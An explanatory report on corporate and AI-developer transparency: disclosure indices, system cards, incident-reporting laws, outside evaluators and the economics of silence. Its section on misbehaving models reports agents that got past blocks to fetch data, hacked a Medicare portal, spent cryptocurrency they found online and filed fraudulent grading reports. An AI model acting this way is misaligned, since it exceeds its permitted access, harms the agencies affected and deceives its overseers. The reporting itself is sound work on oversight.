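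A company may have an ordinary reason for such an agreement, for example to stop landowners from raising their prices when they learn who is buying. That reason becomes weaker once officials have to decide on zoning and permits, because residents can't respond to a proposal they don't know about. Lawyers told Spotlight PA (2026) that the practice conflicts with officials' duties to their constituents, and Pennsylvania legislators have introduced bills to prohibit or discourage it. Microsoft has promised to stop using such agreements with local governments. If it can build data centres without them, other developers will find it harder to argue that the agreements are necessary.

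American law also lets data centres disclose less about their energy use than most other large energy consumers. According to Heatmap, most of those consumers must report their energy use to the federal government, but reporting is voluntary for the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Heatmap describes a bill that would require data centres to report too.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Mind the data gaps* found that some digital companies were extremely transparent in their reporting but many were not. It criticised companies for giving only a "market-based" figure for their carbon emissions, which accounts for the renewable electricity they have contracted to buy. Guidelines also call for a "location-based" figure, which reflects the power stations supplying the local grid and may be much higher. A reader who saw only the market-based figure could think the company had reported its emissions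 fully.

### Government requests and published research

Technology firms have been more open than other firms about government demands for user data. Google published the first report on such requests in 2010, and other companies followed, especially after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of government surveillance in 2013. Reid, Ringel and Pendleton (2024), in *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, found 88 technology companies worldwide that had published reports containing data for 2021. These reports, which American law does not require, cover government requests, decisions to remove content or accounts, or both.

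Telecommunications companies also hold a great deal of personal data, so they make a useful comparison. Access Now's *Going dark*, published by the digital rights group during Donald Trump's first presidency, found that internet and mobile companies led in this kind of reporting, with telecommunications companies far behind. It criticised Vodafone for reporting inconsistently. But in Transparency International's 2014 study, Vodafone was the only company to score at least 50% in all three categories, while Google, which pioneered reports on government requests, scored 2.2 out of ten.

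The reports have serious shortcomings. Access Now found that only 12 of the 70 companies that had ever issued one had kept issuing them every year. Reid and colleagues found that most companies used the reports to inform users, with little sign of dialogue, and that most presented themselves as protectors of users' data. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the reports can help large companies make their market power seem legitimate.

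Technology companies' transparency reports can also leave out useful information. Fast Company Middle East's *Big Tech transparency reports are a big mess* describes a study by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh, who compared the reports of 13 large technology companies with the Santa Clara Principles, a set of guidelines for openness about removing online content. None of the companies followed the principles fully, although many had endorsed them. Most did not break their figures down by country, so readers couldn't tell whether a company that moderated content well in the United States did so elsewhere. Urman said some people call this "transparency washing", meaning companies release only information that makes them look good. Google replied that it had long been a leader in such reporting and would look for ways to expand it.

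Despite these criticisms, technology companies still published more than telecommunications companies did. But a company gives up little by reporting government requests, since the figures mainly show what governments do. Figures on content removal reveal more about the company's own conduct, and Urman and Makhortykh found that much of this information was missing.

Technology companies also publish research that firms in other industries might keep as trade secrets. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and its competitors used it to build their own products. Publishing helps companies recruit scientists and gain prestige. But a company can be open about how a technology works while revealing little about its subsidiaries or data centres.

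### What the law requires of other industries

In some industries, companies have to report failures they might prefer to hide. Airlines operating in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as in-flight fires. Operators of nuclear power stations must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, often within hours, and the commission publishes the reports. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug trials to post summary results on a public register.

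Technology companies have some reporting duties. For example, they usually have to tell people when a breach has exposed their personal data. But American law has no general requirement for a company to report that its software has failed or harmed someone, apart from rules for products such as medical devices and, in California, the most capable AI models.

An industry with strict reporting duties will look more open than one without them, even if its companies are just as reluctant to disclose. For example, when Transparency International carried out its 2014 study, new European and American rules were about to make oil and mining companies publish their payments to governments in each country. Of the 24 companies in the study that the rules would cover, 19 still disclosed their revenue and tax payments in fewer than half the countries where they operated. An oil industry lawsuit had delayed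 the American rules. The industry scored well above average for listing its subsidiaries but resisted disclosing these payments, much as technology companies later resisted disclosing information about data centres in Europe.

British companies show how a law can change what firms publish. They averaged 90% on measures against bribery, the highest average of any country with at least five companies in the study. According to Transparency International, many large British companies had tightened their procedures in response to a strict bribery law that came into force in 2011. Their score is therefore not evidence of an unusually open business culture.

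The law and a company's own preferences partly overlap as explanations, because companies help to shape the law. Microsoft can truthfully say that EU rules treat the figures for each data centre as confidential, but it also asked for those rules. A company that lobbies for permission to withhold information shows a stronger preference for secrecy than one that simply follows existing rules.

### Companies that stay private

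The comparisons of subsidiaries and political spending all cover publicly traded companies. Private companies can reveal much less. In the United States and Canada, a company without publicly traded shares or debt doesn't have to publish financial statements or have them audited, according to Chicago Booth's *When Companies Start to Disclose, It’s Hard to Stop*. The EU bases its requirements on size instead, and generally requires companies with at least 50 employees and €5 million in annual revenue to publish their results.

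This exemption covers private companies in any industry. Chicago Booth's American examples include Cargill, which trades in food and farm products, and the industrial group Koch. The exemption matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic both became leading developers while they were private. Listed companies must publish their revenue, losses and main business risks, so the two firms' silence about these matters showed only that they were private.

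A survey by Michael Minnis and Nemit Shroff suggests why few companies volunteer this information. A small majority of the more than 2,000 European businesses surveyed supported mandatory publication of accounts, but few said they would publish their own voluntarily. Businesses like to read their competitors' accounts but worry about what competitors will learn from theirs. Minnis thinks they may see disclosure as useful if everyone has to do it. A company that doesn't disclose voluntarily may therefore still support a law requiring it and its rivals to do so.

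The case that technology firms are unusually secretive is strongest for the energy and water use of data centres. Large companies lobbied to keep this information confidential, and American law requires them to disclose less than other big energy users. The case is weaker for subsidiaries and political spending, where the gaps are modest and companies' nationality or recent addition to the index may explain much of them. Technology firms are not unusually secretive about government requests for information on users. None of these comparisons covers what companies know about the dangers of their products. The closest equivalents are the incident reports that airlines and nuclear operators must file by law.

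## How much do AI developers disclose, and about what?

AI developers tell the public a fair amount about what their models can do and how customers may use them, but much less about the data and computing power used to build them or what happens once people start using them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of disclosure. The average developer scored 37 points out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition came out that December and was still the latest at the start of December 2026, so its scores describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, which are now well behind the frontier. The table lists the 13 developers in the 2025 edition, but the averages for 2023 and 2024 also include companies that have since left the index.

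| Developer | Main customers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Both | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Both | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Both | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Consumers | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Both | – | – | 26 |
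| Mistral | Both | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Both | – | – | 14 |

Changes in method explain part of the rise in 2024 and part of the later fall. In 2024 developers wrote their own reports for the first time, and each developer published new information on about 17 indicators on average. According to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

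Some developers became more secretive. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31. In 2024 it earned credit for its Llama 2 technical report, which listed the categories of harmful behaviour Meta had considered, but it published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI's GPT-4 report explained how staff and automated systems caught users who broke its rules, and what happened to those users. Wan and colleagues found that the equivalent document for o3 said little more than that the model could refuse to generate certain images.

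Mistral's score on the index fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025. Its 2024 flagship model had open weights, so anyone could download the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Its 2025 flagship was closed, and Mistral scored no points for disclosing the resources used to build it. Over the same period, IBM gained 31 points and reached the highest score in the index's history, so nothing about the industry forces every developer to become more secretive.

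### Training data, computing power and use

The developers scored worst on the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages it contains. They earned an average of 15% of the available points, and eight of the 13 earned none. OpenAI's own submission scored zero on a question asking which of the company's products supplied the most user data for training the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records the answer as "Not disclosed".

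Disclosure about computing power scored 26%. Only IBM and Writer revealed how much computing their final training runs took. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most computing come from the developers that reveal least about it. IBM and Writer were also the only developers to say what their models cost. IBM reported a total of $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million.

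Ten developers disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases by the location-based method. Its market-based estimate was zero because the company matches its electricity use with renewable energy.

Developers averaged 25% on how people use their models and 29% on the models' wider impact, including who the main business and government customers are. None provided detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic did better than most here, because it had published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models and a study of the economic tasks people use them for. Developers that supply businesses often don't have this information, because their customers run the models and don't report back.

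On average, developers disclosed the most about the protections available to people who build products on a model (75%), followed by acceptable use policies (69%) and the release process (69%). Every developer published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model. These documents are cheap to produce and customers need them, and the terms of use can also help the developer defend itself in court.

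### Abilities and risks

Developers publish more about what their models can do than about the harm the models might cause. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of their model's abilities when they released it. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did the same for risks. Good results on ability tests help sell a model, whereas a published list of its dangers could help someone suing the company.

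Outsiders can't do much to check developers' results on ability or risk tests. Two developers, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts needed to repeat their ability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No developer adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the questions may answer them correctly without having the ability they are supposed to measure.

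Eight developers listed the measures they had built into their models to reduce risks, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of whether those measures worked. Nine developers listed the risks they had considered, which at least lets outsiders see what they left out.

Wan and colleagues also found that eight developers described how they prevent people from stealing their models. Companies often argue that openness about security would help attackers. Anthropic and Google cite security to justify not answering other questions, but both disclosed enough about preventing theft to earn the point. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they were keeping a promise to the Biden administration about preventing such theft. Companies made some of the new disclosures in response to the index's requests.

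### Why suppliers to businesses score higher

The four developers that mainly serve businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that mainly serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions may want to know whether the developer trained it on pirated books, while someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably won't ask. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy on these grounds.

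Differences in who wrote the reports don't explain the gap. All four business suppliers wrote their own, which tends to raise a company's score, but so did Google, Meta and OpenAI, which averaged only 36. Amazon is a better reason to doubt the pattern, because it mainly serves businesses but scored 39, about the same as Google. One of the companies that declined to take part said that this type of transparency was not appropriate for a company focused on businesses.

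The top three may also have less to lose from disclosure. IBM and Writer spent little on their models compared with frontier developers, so rivals would gain less from learning how they were made. With only 13 companies, it's hard to separate the effect of a developer's customers from the effect of its competitive position.

Five of the largest American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They think major companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. Large companies also have the staff to write detailed policies, which earn points, while smaller ones are more willing to describe how they build their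 models.

Releasing a model's weights does not make a developer open in other ways. The five developers with open weights averaged 50 points, against 35 for the other eight, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30. A researcher can download one of their models and experiment on it, but still won't know what data it was trained on.

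### Safety reports on new models

The main public source on the dangers of a particular model is its system card, sometimes called a model card, a report the developer publishes alongside the model. It usually describes how the developer tested the model and what the tests found. System cards describe a model at launch, so they can go out of date as the developer changes it. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a website to address this. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the site covers how often models make things up, how likely they are to produce harmful content, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. OpenAI says the site shows a subset of its safety evaluations, so the company still chooses which results the public sees.

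No American law required system cards before 2026, and developers sometimes published them late or not at all. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card the following month. *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* mentions reports that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of some flagship models.

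A late report is still useful to researchers, but by the time it appears, people are already using the model and outsiders can no longer object before the release. Outsiders also can't tell from the delay whether the developer was slow to write up finished tests or had not finished testing.

### Reports of misbehaving models

Testing before release can't reveal everything a model will do, so it also matters whether developers report what goes wrong later. OpenAI's 2026 record is the most detailed, partly because outsiders exposed one incident before the company did.

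In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had found roughly 17,000 posts there and used the site's edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

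OpenAI announced its rules for reporting misalignment on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model ignores its instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, have no target. An employee who thinks OpenAI is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders, but the company makes the final decision.

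OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one of them, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site blocked its request. The model's written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. In another, a model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online during a test and used the money in it to complete its task. OpenAI also reported that a model it used to grade other models had tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

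Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. All four cases it published that week dated from June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. The new deadlines would not have helped much with those three, because they apply only after staff have flagged a case. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. The quickest disclosure on the list is a hopeful sign, since OpenAI published the 6 October incident with the grading model within ten days.

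### The Medicare breach

One of the June incidents affected Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request.

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get into another agency's private data, then hacked a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message a day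 and a half later and spent several days confirming the problem. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

So OpenAI documented the incident about 54 days after the breach. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the Australian government took nine more to tell the prime minister's office, for a total of 92 days. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

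The first delay looks more like poor monitoring than secrecy, since OpenAI couldn't disclose what it had not found. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that its agent had broken into a government system, and others might still have been able to exploit the same weakness. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information. That is a reason to be less alarmed about the damage, but Services Australia couldn't check this until September.

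A company's published list of its own incidents depends on what the company looks for and chooses to include. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of OpenAI's cases to October 2025, while Forlini dates it to January 2026, so outsiders can't be sure even of when the list begins. A rival that has published fewer cases may have safer models, or it may have searched its records less thoroughly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a partial check, since it can only count incidents that somebody has documented. It lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions, and 25 of them involved both going beyond the task and some kind of deception.

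### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Developers increasingly let outside experts examine information that they won't publish. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR much the same access as its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic hopes evaluators can study the evidence in private and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

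Under this arrangement, unlike with a system card, outsiders can look for evidence that the company did not choose to present. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require METR to redact confidential information, but METR can disclose that it has done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Soon after these terms were set, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

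The right to announce a redaction matters a lot because, without it, readers of a report with few findings would not know whether the evaluators had found little or the company had removed what they found. Even with it, readers can't judge the hidden evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's reading of it.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that besides access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

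OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The agreed scope may be the most important of these limits, since evaluators can't report on what they aren't permitted to examine.

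These agreements are voluntary and cover a few developers. Of the 13 developers in the 2025 index, only five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made some of these voluntary practices mandatory. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as well as a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that releases such a model without a report risks a fine of up to $1 million.

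The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

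The Medicare breach caused no reported injuries, so it would probably count only under the part about deception, if at all. The same is true of most cases on OpenAI's list. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was reporting voluntarily because there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California allows 15 days, and its deadline also starts only once the developer knows about the incident.

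The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the EU market. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. One of those experts, Rishi Bommasani, also leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index. When the 2025 index came out, seven of its 13 developers had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Midjourney, AI21 Labs, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Those five must still obey the Act, but have to show that they do in another way.

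Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also report serious incidents, such as security breaches, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Next Web observed that a website full of posts by AI agents does not fit these categories cleanly.

Most of this information goes to officials, not the public. The code encourages developers to consider publishing more, but Wan and colleagues note that the Act itself doesn't require much public disclosure. The main exception is training data, where developers score worst. The Act requires every developer to publish a summary of the data it used, whether or not it has signed the code. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores in future editions of the index. Penalties under the Act were due to begin only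 in August 2026, so they have had little time to change developers' behaviour.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of the documents these laws produce. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks the EU code singles out. It also has a section on "critical safety incidents", California's term, so OpenAI seems to have written it with both sets of rules in mind. Other sections cover security, model reports, advice from outside experts, responsibility for managing risk, and changes to the framework.

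A framework like this lets outsiders hold a company to its own procedures, but it doesn't tell them what the company found by following them. The public learns those findings mainly from reports on individual models, which developers can redact. California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of them in 2027. Readers will learn something about how often serious incidents happen, but not which developers had them.

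## When does a company's silence mean bad news?

A developer that publishes nothing about a danger may have found something alarming, be protecting a secret, or never have looked. Economists who study when outsiders can tell these cases apart start from a result called unravelling. Under ideal conditions, every firm except the worst publishes what it knows, so outsiders can treat silence as proof of the worst. Real markets seldom meet those conditions, and what silence means depends on which condition fails.

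### How unravelling works

Suppose an industry's products have safety levels spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own level and can prove it for free. Outsiders know the spread but not any one firm's level, so they rate every silent firm at the average level of the silent firms. Each firm wants the highest rating it can get.

If firms' levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no firm publishes, outsiders rate them all at 50. A firm at 80 would be underrated, so it publishes its level, as does every other firm above 50. The silent firms now range from 0 to 50, so outsiders rate them at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then do better by publishing too, and the rating of the rest falls to 12.5. This continues until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

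*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it contains and can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. For the same reason, a buyer who is told "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six.

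Unravelling doesn't depend on competition. Grossman showed that even a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again does best by disclosing everything, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called this "extreme skepticism" and applied it to regulated firms as well as salesmen. He pointed out that it works only if the buyer can detect withholding, in effect by checking a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

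Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. If a seller has ten test results and the buyer will look at only three, the seller reports the best three. A sensible buyer then assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. Sellers can therefore keep reporting selectively even when it fools nobody.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions behind unravelling. Among other things, sellers must know their own quality, disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must be willing to pay more for any improvement. Buyers must also know how quality varies across the market and draw the right conclusion from silence. In many markets some sellers stay silent, which suggests at least one of these assumptions usually fails.

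### When publishing is costly

Publishing can hurt a firm even when the news is good, because the firm might have to pay for an audit or its rivals might learn from the results. The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983.

Suppose that each firm loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing. A firm at 90 still publishes, because it ends up with 80, far more than outsiders would rate it if it stayed silent. But a firm at 15 would end up with only 5. The process stops at 20. Silent firms then range from 0 to 20, so outsiders rate them at 10, which is exactly what a firm at 20 would have left after publishing.

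When publishing has a cost, silence is still bad news, but it no longer proves that a firm has the worst score. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so if the cost is 30 points, every firm below 60 stays quiet, and outsiders should rate those firms at 30. Once the cost reaches 50, no firm publishes and outsiders learn nothing from silence. Dranove and Jin observe that highly rated hospitals often advertise their ratings while average ones stay silent, which roughly matches the model.

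The example assumes that publishing harms every firm equally. If the best firms also have the most valuable secrets, publishing may harm them more than it harms weaker firms, and some of the best firms will then stay silent.

### When a firm may have no evidence

Outsiders should judge a silent firm less harshly if it might have nothing to publish. Ronald Dye analysed this possibility in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but only half the firms have any evidence about their safety, and outsiders can't tell which half. A firm without evidence has to stay silent, so a firm with a bad result can stay silent too and be mistaken for one of them.

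Take 1,000 firms. The 500 without evidence have an average safety level of 50. The other 500 publish if their level is above some cut-off, *c*. Since their levels are evenly spread, 5*c* of them fall below the cut-off, and those firms average *c*/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so the average of all the silent firms must equal *c*:

(500 × 50 + 5*c* × *c*/2) ÷ (500 + 5*c*) = *c*

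The solution is about 41. Of the 707 silent firms, 500 have no evidence and 207 are hiding a bad result. Outsiders would have rated a firm they knew nothing about at 50, so silence should lower its rating by only about 9 points. If they regard any firm below 20 as dangerous, silence should raise their estimate of the chance that a firm is dangerous from 20% to about 28%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.6.

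The answer depends heavily on how many firms have no evidence.

| Firms with no evidence | Proper rating of a silent firm | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

A company's silence about a danger strongly suggests bad news if nearly every firm has evidence about it, but means almost nothing if hardly any firm does. So an outsider trying to interpret that silence should first find out whether companies of that kind usually test for the danger.

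A firm can also test its product and learn nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but stays silent about low quality, so the buyer can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. The buyer therefore slightly overrates a low-quality product.

### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

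Dranove and Jin describe work by Steven Shavell, and by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, which shows that a law making firms publish every result can lead them to test less. For example, a drug company might carry out fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

To see why, suppose that no firm knows its own safety level until it runs a test, which costs the equivalent of 5 rating points. Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders who expect every firm to test will assume that a silent firm is hiding the worst possible result and rate it at 0. A firm that tests and publishes can expect a rating of 50 on average, or 45 after paying for the test. Every firm therefore tests, and outsiders learn all the results.

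Now suppose that a law requires firms to publish any results they have. If firms obey it, a silent firm hasn't tested, so outsiders rate it at 50. A firm that tested would get the same rating on average but lose 5 points by testing, so no firm tests and outsiders learn nothing.

The example leaves out other reasons to test, such as finding faults while they are still cheap to fix. A law can also require the test itself. Drug makers, for example, must run trials before regulators approve a medicine. Even then, companies may concentrate on whatever the law makes them report. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which firms that must disclose one aspect of quality invest more in it and less in others.

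### When good firms stay quiet

In these examples, outsiders know only what a firm publishes, but in practice they also hear from its customers, journalists and former employees. A strong firm may therefore say nothing and rely on its reputation, while a middling firm publishes its results so that nobody mistakes it for a poor one. If people come to associate such announcements with middling firms, a strong firm may even look weaker by making one.

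Strong firms may also have little to gain from disclosing their results. Dranove and Jin mention that some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to embrace report cards on their quality. A hospital that is already full, or can't raise its prices, doesn't benefit from attracting more patients. A firm with good results may worry that publishing them will oblige it to publish the next ones, which could be worse.

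Competition can also keep firms quiet. Two rivals may both hide their quality because publishing it would lead to a price war. Firms may also stay quiet because the information could hurt the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker was keen to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. Advertising a less deadly cigarette would have told smokers that smoking could kill them.

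A full hospital's silence is weak evidence about the quality of its care. The cigarette makers' silence was also weak evidence about which brand was worst, but unlike the hospital's, it hid a danger common to all the brands. Comparing companies within an industry can't reveal such a danger if they all have the same reason to keep quiet.

### Do people assume the worst?

Unravelling also depends on how suspicious people are. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one participant, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to another participant, the receiver, or said nothing. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

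If everyone reasoned as Grossman's buyers do, senders would show every number except 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender kept quiet. But a receiver who attached no meaning to silence would guess 3, the average of the five numbers, so a sender with a 2 would do better by hiding it.

Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. The senders seem to have understood this. When asked what they expected receivers to do, they were accurate on average, and their answers were closely related to how much they withheld.

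Naive outsiders change the result in the earlier example. Suppose that every firm has evidence and can publish it for free, but that half of outsiders always rate a silent firm at 50, while the other half work out the correct average. Firms below about 33 then stay silent. Their true average is about 17, so the two groups' ratings of 50 and 17 average about 33, and a firm at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing.

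When firms are exploiting a naive audience, silence is much worse news than many people realise. A silent firm then deserves a rating of only 17, compared with 41 in Dye's case, where half of the firms have no evidence. The two industries could look similar from outside, since in both some firms publish good results and the rest say nothing.

The experiment was a game with small whole numbers, and professional investors or regulators might be more suspicious than its participants. But the participants also knew more than the public usually does. They knew that the sender had seen a number, what the possible numbers were, and that the sender wanted a high guess.

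### Salad dressing and restaurants

Studies of real markets also suggest that people don't fully infer bad news from silence. Alan Mathios (2000) compared sales of salad dressing before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the change, low-fat dressings generally carried labels voluntarily, while many fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied considerably in fat content. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share.

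Unravelling had therefore begun but stopped partway. If shoppers had already assumed that every unlabelled dressing was as fatty as possible, the new labels couldn't have put them off. Some of them may never have thought about fat until they saw the amount on the bottle.

Restaurant hygiene is a clearer comparison because inspectors visit the restaurants anyway. A restaurant can't claim to have no evidence, and posting its inspection report in the window costs almost nothing. Yet Dranove and Jin note that restaurants did not usually disclose their reports until regulations required it. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose after Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Restaurants evidently had room to improve, but diners had not reacted strongly enough to silence to give them sufficient reason to do so.

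### When silence protects something valuable

Several studies have tested whether valuable secrets make companies disclose less. Having many secrets and publishing little might have a common cause, such as a company's industry, so a correlation between them isn't enough evidence. Glaeser therefore used the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that American states adopted in different years. If firms become less open when their own state adopts the law, and firms elsewhere don't, the law is a more likely cause than a nationwide trend.

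Firms that came to rely more on trade secrecy became less transparent overall. They published more on other subjects, but not enough to make up for what they withheld.

A change in employment law had a similar effect. Courts in some states adopted the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a judge can stop people from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead them to use their old employer's secrets. This makes secrets less likely to leak through departing employees, so a firm has more to lose by publishing them itself. After courts adopted the doctrine, firms disclosed less about who their customers were, especially in industries where new competitors posed a greater threat.

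In both cases, firms became more secretive after the law changed, and there was no sign that their products had become worse. An outsider who assumed the firms had gone silent to hide defects would have been wrong.

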